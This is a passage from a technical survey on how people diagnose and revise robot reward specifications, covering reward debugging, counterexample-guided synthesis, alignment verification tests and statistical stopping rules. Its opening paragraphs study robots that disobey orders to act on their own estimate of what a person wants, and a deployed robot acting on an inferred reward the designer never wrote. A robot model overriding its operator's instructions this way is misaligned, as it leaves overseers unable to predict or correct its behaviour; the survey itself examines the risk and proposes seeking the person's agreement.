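*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) examines when a robot should follow its own estimate of what a person wants instead of the person's order. With a perfect model of the person, the robot can always do at least as well as one that obeys blindly. A robot whose model lacks features that matter to the person disobeys too often, while one whose model has extra, irrelevant features leans towards obedience and still does better than a blindly obedient robot. The paper therefore recommends giving robots a more complex model than they seem to need, though the added complexity slows inference because the robot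 has more weights to estimate.

Software methods deal with the problem by letting the tool make suggestions and a person decide on them. In *Intent Formalization*, the TiCoder workflow proposes tests, and the user approves or rejects each one. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for corrections. A language model may draft the general rule behind a correction, but a human operator must approve the rule before it becomes part of the specification. The program first runs the case on the current implementation and doesn't propose it as a counterexample if it already passes.

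He and Dragan's method is less strict. The designer writes every revision, but under the formal objective the deployed robot plans with its own belief about the intended reward, not with the last reward the designer wrote. The simulations suggest that this can improve behaviour, but the person reads one specification while the robot acts on another, so predictions based on the written text will sometimes fail. To avoid this, a robot could present its inferred weights as a proposed revision, along with an environment where the old and new weights lead to different routes. It would act on the new weights only after the person agreed.

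## How people change a specification after seeing the behaviour

When a person dislikes what a robot does, the specification may be wrong, the training may have failed, the person may have misunderstood the robot, or seeing the behaviour may have changed what the person wants. Each cause calls for a different response, so the person should identify the cause before rewriting the specification.

### Diagnosing a surprise

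As with the delivery robot's two yards, the most useful check compares what the robot did, $\tau$, with what the person would have liked it to do in the same situation, $\tau^*$. The robot scores both under the written reward and takes the difference:

$$\Delta = R(\tau^*) - R(\tau).$$

If $\Delta$ is negative, the unwanted behaviour scores higher than the wanted one, and the person should rewrite the specification. In the second round with the cup, the arm went round the whole table, which scored −16 under $R_2$. The route the person wanted scored −50, so $\Delta$ was −34. If $\Delta$ is zero, the two runs score the same, and the person has to add to the specification whatever makes one of them better.

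A positive $\Delta$ means that the specification rates some other behaviour above the one the robot learned, which suggests that the training is at fault. Suppose the arm had still carried the cup over the laptop after the person wrote $R_3$. That route scores −18 and the detour round the laptop scores −10, so $\Delta$ would be 8. The person should keep the reward unchanged and train the arm for longer, in more varied scenes or with another algorithm, since a reward that works with one algorithm may fail with another.

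Changing the reward in that situation could do harm later. If the person raised the laptop penalty from 5 to 20, the best route in this scene would stay the same. But once the training worked, the arm would take up to 40 extra steps, instead of 10, to avoid two steps above the laptop.

The robot has to do the scoring, because the person may read the specification differently. In round 2, a person scoring by hand would have counted only the laptop as an object, got −10 for the route they wanted and −16 for the long way round, and blamed the training. If the person's scores differ from the robot's, the person has misunderstood how the robot applies the specification. In this example, clearing up the misunderstanding also shows what to rewrite. In other cases, the person may not mind the behaviour once they understand it, and no revision is necessary.

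A change of mind is harder to detect because no score measures it, so the person needs a record of their earlier judgements. Suppose they said before training that the cup could pass above a stack of papers, but they object when they see it happen. The reward now needs a new penalty, even though it matched their earlier intent. Without the record, this looks the same as a specification that was wrong from the start. The difference matters when a robot infers intent from earlier drafts, as in assisted robust reward design, because that method treats every draft as evidence of one fixed intent.

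| Cause | What points to it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is wrong | The unwanted behaviour scores at least as well as the wanted behaviour | Rewrite the specification |
| Training failed | The wanted behaviour scores higher, but the robot does not produce it | Change the training and keep the specification |
| The person misunderstood the robot | The person's scores differ from the robot's, or the behaviour turns out to be acceptable | Show or explain more, then check whether anything still needs rewriting |
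| The person's wishes changed | The person judges a case differently from before | Rewrite the specification, recheck earlier approvals and give older drafts less weight |

The comparison works only if the robot can perform $\tau^*$. If chance affects the outcome, the robot should compare averages over several runs, since a single bad run may be unlucky. The comparison also requires a written reward, which many robots lack, for example because they learned by imitating demonstrations.

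### What people learn from watching a failure

Without a score, people have to work out the cause from the behaviour, and they seem to be bad at it. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot in which five people watched a simulated robot arm fail to put objects where they belonged, then tried to pick out the features of the scene that mattered. None did better than chance.

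The user study by Merker and colleagues tests more directly whether watching a robot helps people correct it. Twelve people taught a real arm to carry a mug upright, close to the table and away from both a laptop and people. The robot had already learned from a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected one of these aims. Each participant then gave three further demonstrations for each of two neglected aims, under three conditions:

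- In the unguided condition, the robot simply asked for demonstrations.
- In the rollout condition, it first carried out the task as it had learned it.
- In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop.

Merker and colleagues measured how much the new demonstrations improved the reward the robot inferred. On their scale, 1 is the difference between the worst and best available paths.

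| Condition | Average change |
|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 |
| Rollout | −0.016 |
| Explanation | +0.021 |

Watching the robot made no detectable difference compared with no guidance (p = 0.97). Explanation led to significantly better results than either (p < 0.001), although the gain was only about 2% of the scale. The participants knew all four aims and heard them again before each condition, so they had not forgotten them. Apparently, they could not tell from seeing one run which aim to concentrate on.

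The result is weaker evidence against inspection than it may seem. Participants saw only one run per task and had nothing to compare it with. The explanations also had an advantage because they always named the right feature, which a robot would sometimes get wrong, and because the learning algorithm gave the new demonstrations extra weight on that feature. In the other conditions, participants received no specific request, so the algorithm could not apply this weighting. The study tests inspection and revision by demonstration, but not rewriting a specification.

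The robot decides which feature to name by looking at how much each one varies across the original demonstrations. A person who is trying to keep the mug away from the laptop will keep it at a fairly similar distance each time, so a widely varying distance suggests indifference or neglect. The robot compares this variation with the variation in simulations where a feature did or did not matter, and asks about the feature that people most likely neglected.

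*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) proposed that a robot should tell people what it takes the reward to be when only the person knows the true reward. It reported no known comprehensive comparison of ways to explain a reward and outlined an experiment to provide one.

### Confirming what the robot should ignore

Peng and colleagues use contrast to help people find the cause of a failure. Their example is a household robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs in a factory and crashes when its new owner asks for a glass one. If a clip shows the robot hitting the coffee table, the owner may well blame the table. The owner is much more likely to suspect the glass after seeing a second clip in which the robot succeeds in the same scene with a ceramic mug.

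The method has five steps.

1. The person watches the robot and says whether it failed.
2. If it did, they demonstrate the task once in the same scene.
3. The program edits the scene, for example by changing an object's colour or removing it, and looks for the smallest edit that makes the robot act as the person did.
4. The person sees the edited scene and says whether the changed feature should matter to the task.
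5. If it shouldn't, the program copies the demonstration into many scenes in which that feature varies, and trains the robot on all of them.

In step 3, the program minimises the number of changed features, subject to

$$|a_t^{\text{edited}} - a_t^{\text{person}}| < \epsilon \quad \text{at every step } t,$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance.

The question in step 4 helps separate two of the diagnoses. If the mug's material is irrelevant, the robot has learned too narrow a rule and needs more varied training. If the owner says the material matters, perhaps because they think of the glass object as a cup and not a mug, the task the robot learned in the factory differs from what the owner wants. The program then trains only on the owner's demonstration and does not extend it to other materials.

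Peng and colleagues tested the method with 20 people on 12 tasks each, in two simple grid-like worlds and a simulation of a robot arm. Participants first saw only the failure and named the feature they thought had caused it. They then saw the edited scene and answered again. Their second answers were significantly more accurate in all three settings (p < 0.001). Accuracy improved most in the robot arm simulation, which had 29 shapes and 81 colours to consider.

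The improvement is unsurprising, because the edited scene usually differed from the original in the feature participants had to name. Participants also had a second attempt at each question, and no comparison group looked at the same failure twice. The paper calls the experiment between-subject, although the same people answered in both conditions, and its chi-squared test assumes the answers are independent. Spotting a difference between two scenes is clearly easier than guessing a cause from one, but these problems make the size of the benefit uncertain.

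Judging whether the feature should matter was harder. The researchers gave participants a goal for each task, such as going to the blue object. When the edited scene contradicted that goal, for instance by showing a red object, participants recognised this 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, their answers would have trained the robot to ignore a feature that mattered. A robot could guard against this by showing what it would do after the change and asking for confirmation.

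More accurate answers also led to better policies after retraining, but the researchers simulated the retraining for this test instead of using demonstrations from participants. They used the right feature as often as participants had named it and a random one otherwise, so the better policies follow almost directly from the better answers.

The study tests inspection, contrast and a revision of the training data. Its method needs a list of the features that might matter and a way to edit each one. The program treats each feature as either relevant or irrelevant, so a person can't answer, for example, that "blue and green are both fine, but red isn't".

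### Marking bad behaviour and saying why

Peng and colleagues' method suits a robot that has the right goal but fails at the task. A reward that leaves something out needs a different kind of correction, because the robot is already succeeding according to the reward it was given.

Most interfaces for correcting learned behaviour ask people which of several examples they prefer. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six such interfaces, three for reinforcement learning agents and three for language models. They display behaviour in very different ways, but all collect a preference or a ranking in the end. A preference records which run is better, but not why.

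ITERS, a method by Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, also asks for the reason. After every 10,000 or 20,000 steps of training, the program shows the person the agent's ten best runs according to the current reward. The person marks any stretch of unwanted behaviour and explains the mark in one of three ways:

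- by naming a feature of the situation, such as the car's position across the road
- by naming the actions that were wrong
- by writing a simple rule, such as "more than five orders in a week"

The explanation helps the program to generalise. For each marked stretch, it generates 10,000 variations that keep the parts the person named and randomise everything else. It then trains a neural network, $R_s$, to predict how many times the person has marked behaviour like this. The network's output becomes a penalty in the next round of training:

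$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, R_s(\text{the last few steps}).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which grows each time the person marks the same behaviour again. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward the behaviour people complained about. Its text describes a penalty.)

In one of the tests, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid gets 1 point for reaching a goal, loses 1 for each step forward and loses nothing for turning on the spot. If the goal is eight steps away, walking there earns −7 in total, so the agent turns in circles for ever and earns 0. After three marks with $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent loses about 0.3 for each step it spends turning in circles. Ignoring discounting, it then loses more by circling for 24 steps than by walking to the goal.

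Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks, each with a reward that left something out.

| Task | Missing from the reward | Behaviour marked | Marks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | A cost for turning | Four turns in a row | 3 |
| Motorway driving | A cost for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 123 |
| Stock management | A cost for deliveries | More than five orders in a week | 4 |

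With the best value of $\lambda$, the agents learned to behave about as well as agents trained on the complete reward. On the motorway task, the measure was how often they changed lanes. That task needed far more marks because a car can change lanes too often in many different ways.

In the experiments, a program gave the feedback instead of people. It marked every stretch of behaviour that met the criterion in the table, though at most one per round on the grid, and its explanations were always correct. Real people would miss some cases, and they may not notice that the reward lacks a penalty. The experiments therefore test only whether a program can turn accurate complaints into a better reward. Gajcin and colleagues list a user study as future work.

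Showing the agent's highest-scoring runs is a sensible way to look for faults in a reward, since an agent that exploits a loophole will score well. It is less useful for finding training failures, which tend to score badly. ITERS also treats every complaint as evidence of a fault in the reward. An agent that has trained for only 10,000 steps may behave badly just because it has more to learn, and a person who marks that behaviour adds a penalty that the fully trained agent may not need.

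With ITERS, the person does not have to write a formula but does have to tune $\lambda$ by trial and error. On the grid, 0.2 worked less well than 0.1, probably because a strong penalty discouraged good actions too. On the motorway, 0.5 and 1 were too weak to reduce lane changes within 50 rounds, and only a value of 2 worked. The researchers found these values by trying several and comparing the results with the complete reward, which a person in ordinary use would not have.

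After a few rounds, the specification consists of the original reward and a neural network. Nobody can check what the network penalises by reading it, although the person's explanations give some idea of what it should penalise.

### Describing the change in words

A person can also describe the problem and have a language model rewrite the reward as code. The code is easier to inspect than a neural network because the person can compare the old version with the new one. In the Gran Turismo experiments, rewriting the reward this way worked much better with human comments than with the language model's own.

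The comments still depend on the person's diagnosis of the problem. If the person with the cup writes "the arm stays too far from the laptop", a reasonable programmer would lower the penalty, which can't produce the route the person wants. The comment "the arm goes round the table even when the table is empty" would point the programmer to the cause, but the person can write it only after seeing what the arm does when the table is empty.

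A language model may also change parts of the reward that the person didn't mention. A programmer can see this by comparing the code, but other people would need to see a situation where the old and new rewards lead to different behaviour.

### Correcting a logical rule

With a logical specification, people can read a counterexample and edit the rule themselves. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* (Danas, 2016) studied how the form of the counterexample affects this. In one task, a coursework policy let a class's teaching assistants and professor grade assignments, but it was also meant to prevent students from grading their own work. A program searching for violations finds a teaching assistant who also has to submit one of the class's assignments. The repair is to add a condition that bars assistants from grading assignments they have to submit themselves.

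The program can report this case along with many other students, classes and assignments, or report only the facts that make the rule fail. Danas calls the smaller version a minimal counterexample and compares it with the larger ones that the standard tool produces.

Hundreds of online workers read plain-English versions of the specification and counterexamples and tried to find the faulty part. In a separate study, Brown University undergraduates who knew Alloy well edited the original specification. The table shows how many attempts they needed on average, including for a second task about an address book.

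| Participants | Task | Standard counterexamples | Minimal counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | Grading policy | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Online workers | Address book | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Alloy users | Grading policy | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Alloy users | Address book | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.002). According to the thesis's abstract, minimal counterexamples helped in some cases and harmed in others, but these results show no significant harm. In some further comparisons, people did a task twice and needed fewer attempts with the standard counterexamples, but in most of these they used the standard version second, after they had already worked out the answer.

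It is also unclear how much the online workers used the counterexamples. Half of them finished within about 80 seconds, and Danas suspects that many did not read the examples carefully. The fault in the grading policy is easy to guess without them because most people know that students shouldn't mark their own work. The address book has no such clue, and between them the workers gave nearly every possible answer for it.

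Common sense strongly affected people's answers in an earlier round of the research. Danas presented the address book as a catalogue, a set of web pages or a postal system, without changing its logic. With minimal counterexamples, 63% of people found the fault in the catalogue version, but only 40% did in the web version. Averaged over the three versions, the type of counterexample made little difference. This suggests that people will judge a robot's counterexamples partly by what they know about cups and laptops, whatever is written about them in the specification. That helps when the specification has omitted something obvious, but helps less when the robot's situation is unusual.

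People can also find a fault without understanding it. In another of Danas's studies, 124 of 200 online workers picked the faulty line in a specification, but only 80 of those 124 could explain what was wrong with it, even though Danas marked the explanations leniently. Someone who can't explain the fault is unlikely to rewrite the line well.

These studies test inspection, and the Alloy users also edited a specification. None of the studies involved a robot or a learned policy. Every participant saw a counterexample of one kind or the other, so the results can't show whether people revise better with counterexamples than without them.

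### Correcting a robot during the task

In the methods so far, the person waits for a run to finish before correcting it. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studied corrections made during a task, with robots that explained themselves as they worked. A person commanded three simulated scouts looking for a safe path across a 20 × 20 map. The scouts could also investigate bombs, explore the map and collect gold, which took extra time. The researchers gave each commander, but not the scouts, percentages for how much each of the four goals mattered.

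In each round, every scout proposed a move and explained it. The commander accepted or rejected each proposal, and the scouts used the answers in two ways to update their estimate of the percentages. First, people tend to accept proposals that suit their goals, so a rejected detour to collect gold suggests that gold matters less than time. Second, the scouts assumed that the commander was trying to teach them. Three proposals allow eight combinations of answers, so the scouts drew inferences from the commander's choice of one combination over the other seven.

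The scouts also modelled what the commander was likely to understand, and used this model to decide what to explain. They left out what they had already said and emphasised what had changed. The commander rated the explanations, and the scouts adjusted them accordingly.

Participants saw one of three types of explanation, chosen at random. Yuan and colleagues report that the scouts could infer people's goals during the game and make their own estimates understandable. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) likewise describes the results as evidence that people and scouts learned about each other's values. But some explanations helped people work better with the scouts without making them think the scouts understood them better. Lee and Richter found a similar gap between performance and people's impressions in their teaching studies.

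The experiment tests how the robot models the person, chooses what to tell them and learns from their response, but not how the person discovers and repairs a mistake in a specification. The commanders never wrote their goals down in a form the scouts could misread, and they had no reason to change their minds. If a commander asked for speed and then regretted that choice after seeing the scouts run past a pile of gold, the scouts would have to treat the new preference as evidence about the old percentages.

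### Checking that a repair has not broken something else

A correction for one situation can cause a fault in another, as the penalty in $R_2$ did when it kept the arm away from the whole table. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a routine called the Alignment Flywheel for repeatedly checking and repairing a reward. They keep the reward separate from any particular policy so that a repair remains useful when developers replace the robot or its learning algorithm.

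The initial reward comes from examples of expert behaviour and gives high scores to states like those in the examples. Each round of the routine then goes as follows.

1. One group of programs searches for states where the reward is wrong, such as a high score for something the experts never did. A second group keeps track of what the search has missed and directs it there.
2. The system groups similar faults and shows a selection to a human expert. When the expert confirms a fault, the system applies the same label to similar cases.
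3. The expert or a program proposes a repair. This can be a local patch, new training examples or a change to how the reward converts its raw scores into points.
4. The system searches for new faults around the repair and tests it against a library of behaviour that people have already approved.
5. The expert reviews the results and decides whether to accept the repair.

The library in step 4 would have caught the mistake in $R_2$ if it had contained a scene with an empty table in which the person had approved of the arm going straight across. Because the arm counts the table as an object, $R_2$ gives that route −38 and the long way round −16. The test would have failed before the person accepted the new penalty and shown them the scene that explains the fault.

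This proposal was presented in a conference track for speculative ideas, with a toy illustration but no user study. Sharing labels between similar faults saves the expert time but also spreads the expert's mistakes. Someone whose wishes have changed would also have to update the library, or the tests would reject repairs the person now wants.

The routine also focuses more on the reward than on what a robot learns from it. Some of its programs monitor policies in simulation, but mainly to find gaps in the search. An expert could approve a sound reward and still not know how a robot trained on it will behave. Practitioners in the study by Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues found this hard to predict from the reward alone, so the expert would still need to inspect the new policy after each accepted repair.

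## When the loop converges and how to judge alignment sufficient

Every accepted repair leads to another inspection, so the person needs a reason to believe the rounds will end. The standard argument comes from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that meet a formal specification.

In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), one program proposes a candidate solution and a second program, the verifier, looks for a case where it fails. The first program adds this case to a list and proposes a new candidate that handles every case on the list. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) explains that this process must stop if the number of candidates is finite, because each iteration rules out at least one.

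The same argument applies to a person revising a specification. Suppose they could write any of $N$ specifications, and exactly one matches their intent. Each counterexample rules out at least the specification that produced it, so after at most $N-1$ rounds only the intended one remains.

This bound is usually too large to be useful. A Hungry Thirsty reward has four numbers with nine possible values each, so there are $9^4 = 6{,}561$ possible rewards and the bound is 6,560 rounds. If every round ruled out half of the remaining rewards, 13 rounds would be enough.

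The delivery robot shows how much depends on the choice of counterexample. Suppose the owner's intended penalty for mud is an odd number from 1 to 31, which gives 16 candidates. Depending on the yard, going round the mud adds an even number of steps from 2 to 30. The robot goes round whenever the penalty exceeds the number of extra steps.

| Yard shown in each round | Most rounds needed |
|---|---|
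| The smallest yard in which the robot goes wrong | 15 |
| A yard that splits the remaining penalties in half | 4 |
| A yard picked by someone who already knows the right penalty | 2 |

The 15 rounds occur when the robot starts with a penalty of 1 and the right value is 31. The smallest yard in which it goes wrong has a two-step detour, which rules out only the value 1. The owner tries 3, the next yard rules out only 3, and so on. A yard with a 16-step detour rules out far more values. If the owner wants the robot to take the detour, the penalty must be at least 17, and otherwise it must be at most 15.

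A teacher who knows that the right penalty is 9 can teach it with only the yards whose detours are 8 and 10 steps. The teaching dimension is the number of examples such a teacher needs for the hardest target. Jha and Seshia (2015) prove in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* that CEGIS needs at least this many counterexamples in the worst case. The robot does not know the intended penalty, so it will usually need more.

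If the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many candidates and the process isn't guaranteed to end. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) examines whether better counterexamples would help in this case. According to Jha and Seshia, always using the smallest counterexample doesn't increase the range of problems that CEGIS can solve. Using only counterexamples smaller than some correct example already seen reduces that range, at least for a program that can remember everything. This would be like testing the robot only in yards smaller than a yard where the owner has already approved its route. The theorems are about programs, and neither paper involves a person or a robot.

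An owner who wants the robot to avoid mud whenever there is a dry way round might start with a mud penalty of 3 and add 2 after each failure. If no detour in their yards adds more than 20 steps, the penalty is sufficient after nine revisions, when it reaches 21. If detours can be any length, every penalty fails somewhere, and the owner could revise for ever even though each revision seems to improve the robot.

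### Whether people meet the premises

The argument assumes that the intended specification is among the candidates. This assumption fails in the second round with the cup, because no value of the penalty produces the wanted route while the robot counts the table as an object. In their Lunar Lander study, Muslimani and colleagues explicitly assume that the eight features can express the goal. The assumption held in Hungry Thirsty, where every participant could choose $[0, 0, 1, 1]$, but more than half still submitted an invalid reward.

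A second premise is that the person never misjudges a case. When Peng and colleagues asked people whether a changed feature contradicted their goal, people missed the contradiction 21% of the time. Even with a 5% error rate, a person has only a 51% chance of judging 13 cases in a row correctly. Under strict elimination, a single error can permanently rule out the intended specification.

A program can tolerate mistaken judgements by looking for the reward that agrees with the most judgements instead of discarding every reward that conflicts with one. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the mistakes do not change which reward comes out best if people are more likely than not to judge each pair correctly, some available reward fits all the correct judgements, and there are enough judgements for the errors to average out.

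The person must also keep the same intent throughout. If they change their mind, some of their earlier judgements will rule out specifications that they now want, and the bound of $N-1$ rounds no longer holds. Showing them a few old cases again would reveal the change.

Finally, the search must find a counterexample whenever one exists. Jha and Seshia distinguish a verifier that can prove a candidate correct from one that can only report finding nothing wrong. The failure searches available for learned robot policies are of the second kind. The robot also relies on the person to recognise a counterexample, so a fault can survive if either the search or the person misses it.

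The loop also assumes that training succeeds, an assumption CEGIS does not need. The CEGIS verifier tests the candidate program itself, whereas the person in this loop tests a policy trained on the candidate specification. If training fails, the person may reject a correct specification.

### Revisions that undo earlier ones

CEGIS makes progress because every new candidate has to handle all the old counterexamples. A person revising by hand has no such constraint and may bring back an earlier problem while fixing the latest one.

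This could easily happen with the cup. When the arm goes round the whole table, the person lowers the penalty from 5 to 1, and the arm carries the cup above the laptop again. They raise the penalty, the arm avoids the table again, and this can repeat indefinitely.

Saving both scenes as tests would end the cycle. In the scene with the laptop, the arm must not pass above it, which requires a penalty greater than 4/3. With an empty table, the arm should go straight across, which requires a penalty less than 4/3. No penalty passes both tests, so the person learns that changing this number can't help.

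Each saved test should include the scene and what the person wanted to happen there. Approved behaviour is also worth saving, as in the library that Malomgré and Simoens propose. After each revision, the person trains the robot once and a program runs all the saved scenes, which takes few resources in simulation. A policy that passes them all may still fail in new situations.

### Testing whether the person understands the robot

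The person may reasonably stop revising the specification when they understand the learned policy well enough and it matches their intent well enough. An obvious test of their understanding is to have them predict what the robot will do in new situations.

A person can get a perfect score on a short test and still often mispredict the robot's behaviour. In the closed-loop teaching study by Lee and colleagues, participants predicted the robot's path in six new environments for each task. If the environments were a random sample, a perfect score would show only, with 95% confidence, that the person's error rate is below 39%. Ten correct predictions out of ten would lower that limit to 26%.

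*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* describes four tests:

- The person explains in their own words what the robot considers and how important each factor is.
- They pick the relevant features from a list and weight them.
- They choose the robot's best path from several.
- They demonstrate the path they think is best for the robot.

For the tests about features, the score is the number of features and pairwise rankings that the person and the robot have in common, divided by the number that either of them has. Suppose the robot uses two features, mud and steps, and gives mud the larger weight. A person who lists mud, steps and shade, in that order of importance, has three features and three rankings. Three of these six items match the robot's, so the score is 0.5. This person would still predict every path correctly in a yard without shade.

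A person can also score perfectly on features and still misunderstand the robot. Someone who thinks mud costs 5 when it costs 3 names the right features in the right order and scores 1. But in the yard with two patches of mud, they would expect the robot to take a detour, when it drives straight through.

The score for a demonstrated path is

$$BD = 1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*)},$$

where $\xi^*$ is the best path and $\xi^H$ is the person's. This formula fails when all the rewards are penalties. Under $R_3$ the best route for the cup scores −10 and the long way round scores −16, so a person who demonstrates the long way gets 1.6, more than the 1 they would get for a perfect answer. Dividing by the difference between the best and worst routes would give 0.25 instead.

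Sanneman's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), includes such tests in a broader proposal of the same name, in which the robot infers a person's goals through interaction and explains what it has inferred so that the person can teach it more effectively. Sanneman proposed four metrics of how well a person's reward matches a robot's and tested them in an experiment with people. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together, found two components, feature alignment (similarity of the features and weights) and policy alignment (similarity of the resulting behaviour). A stopping test should therefore measure both. However, the experiment studied how well the person's understanding matched the robot's reward, and did not involve revising a specification.

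*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) also found that people who describe an agent better may not predict its actions better. In the study, 124 people watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw which parts of the screen influenced the agent, some saw bars showing the kinds of reward it expected, some saw both and some saw neither. People who saw both had significantly better mental-model scores than people who saw neither. But Anderson and colleagues report that, in some situations, the people who saw both predicted the agent's next action worse than any other group. The study tested only the conceptual model.

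### Certifying a robot with a few questions

A person who understands a robot still has to decide whether it does what they want. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) try to construct a driving test for robots, with a short set of questions that can be given to any robot and that only an aligned one can pass.

They call a policy $\pi$ $\epsilon$-value aligned if, in every state $s$,

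$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $R$ is the person's reward, $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve from state $s$ onwards, and $V^{\pi}_R(s)$ is the expected reward of the robot's policy from $s$ onwards. When $\epsilon = 0$, the robot's policy is optimal under $R$ in every state.

To build the test, a program finds the best actions in each state under the person's reward. For each best action $a$ and each worse action $b$, it requires the robot's weights $w'$ to satisfy

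$$w'^\top\big(\Phi^{(s,a)} - \Phi^{(s,b)}\big) > 0.$$

The vector $\Phi^{(s,a)}$ lists the discounted total of each feature that the robot would accumulate by taking action $a$ and then following the person's best policy. Many of these conditions follow from others, so the program can drop them and keep a short list.

If the delivery robot's owner wants a mud penalty of 3 and every detour adds an even number of steps, the robot's penalty only has to be greater than 2 and less than 4. The owner can check this by asking whether the robot prefers a two-step detour to crossing the mud, and whether it prefers crossing to a four-step detour. The inequalities have to be strict because a robot with a penalty of exactly 2 is indifferent between a two-step detour and crossing the mud, so it may cross.

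Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can verify alignment exactly if they can read the robot's weights, sample its rewards or values, or ask which of two paths it prefers. In one small gridworld, two of these path comparisons were enough to certify any robot that met their assumptions.

These assumptions are demanding. The robot must always act optimally for some reward, and this reward must be a weighted sum of features that the robot and the person share. Learned policies often act suboptimally. The arm that learned to keep away from the middle of the table would behave correctly in any test scene with the laptop in the middle, but the mathematics would not justify any conclusion about other scenes.

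A tester who can only observe actions cannot certify a robot exactly, because a policy that acts partly at random may choose differently next time. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of picking the states to test. The most accurate used a method for teaching a reward through a few informative paths. Picking critical states required the most questions, many of them redundant.

The person must also be able to state their own reward, and someone who can do that has little need for the loop. Brown and colleagues therefore built approximate tests from a person's preferences between pairs of paths in a driving simulation. With a simulated person, some tests classified every robot correctly, and one used only six questions selected from 100 preferences. In a pilot with preferences from real people, the resulting test was 72% accurate, which is too low to rely on alone.

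They also prove that two questions can establish approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward. But for each "question", the tester must construct a special environment and see the robot's entire policy in it, and the robot must again act optimally. The theorem shows how much a test can achieve when the tester can assume the robot is rational, but it doesn't offer a practical way to test a learned policy.

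Brown and colleagues study only the final check, after a robot has finished learning. In the loop, the same test could help when somebody retrains or replaces an approved robot, because the questions work for any robot and the person's intent has not changed.

### Scoring the specification

A person can also check a reward without training a robot on it. In their 2025 paper, Muslimani and colleagues introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares how a person and a reward rank the same set of runs. It applies Kendall's $\tau_b$ to pairs of runs:

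$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. Complete agreement gives a score of 1.

The person with the cup likes the detour round the laptop best, the long way round the table second, and the straight route over the laptop least. Three routes make three pairs to compare.

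| Reward | Pairs in the person's order | Pairs in the opposite order | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | 1 | 2 | −0.33 |
| $R_2$ | 1 | 2 | −0.33 |
| $R_3$ | 3 | 0 | 1 |

By this measure, the first revision made no progress, although it did stop the arm from passing over the laptop.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Nor does the safe form of shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell described, as long as the runs being compared start in the same way. However, a narrow set of runs can hide faults elsewhere. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including runs that differ in kind. They found that scores from 12 varied runs of Hungry Thirsty correlated strongly with scores from 1,200.

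Their 11 practitioners picked the better of two rewards 65% of the time without help and 93% of the time when they could see the coefficient. A plot of the two rankings raised this to 95%. They also rated the work as less demanding. The conditions favoured the coefficient, because the researchers used the task metric both to produce the "expert" ranking behind it and to decide which reward was better. A real expert's ranking would take time to produce and would contain mistakes.

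The Lunar Lander study is more relevant to stopping, because participants adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. The five people without the coefficient evidently stopped too early, as their agents landed on the pad only 20% of the time. Agents trained by the six who saw the coefficient after every change landed on it 63% of the time, even though these participants made slightly fewer changes (44 on average, compared with 50). The difference in landing rate was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but a two-sided test would give about 0.08. Even with the coefficient, agents missed the pad in more than a third of attempts, so a specification that satisfies its author and scores well can still be inadequate.

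Both studies tested how people judge a specification, and participants in the second also revised one. The coefficient scores only the specification, so a person still has to watch the learned policy.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a person watches $n$ randomly drawn situations and sees no failure. If the policy fails in a fraction $p$ of situations, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

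$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 clean situations, the failure rate is below about 1%. At ten seconds each, watching them takes 50 minutes.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean situations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the robot fails in one situation, the person needs to check 473 situations instead of 299 to conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how serious a failure is and how often the robot works. At that rate, a robot that makes 20 deliveries a day could still fail once every five days on average.

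The calculation assumes that the situations are independent, that they occur as often in the sample as they will in use, and that the person notices every failure. If the person overlooks one failure in five, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.2%. A low average failure rate can also hide a situation in which the robot always fails. For example, a room layout that accounts for 0.5% of the robot's work has a 22% chance of not appearing in 300 random situations.

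Repeating the test after each revision weakens it. Suppose a person tests ten successive policies, each of which fails 1% of the time, and stops at the first one that shows no failures in 300 situations. Each policy has about a 5% chance of passing, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten passes. To keep the overall chance near 5%, the person would need 528 situations per test. The situations must also be new each time, since a revision made in response to the old ones may have fixed only those.

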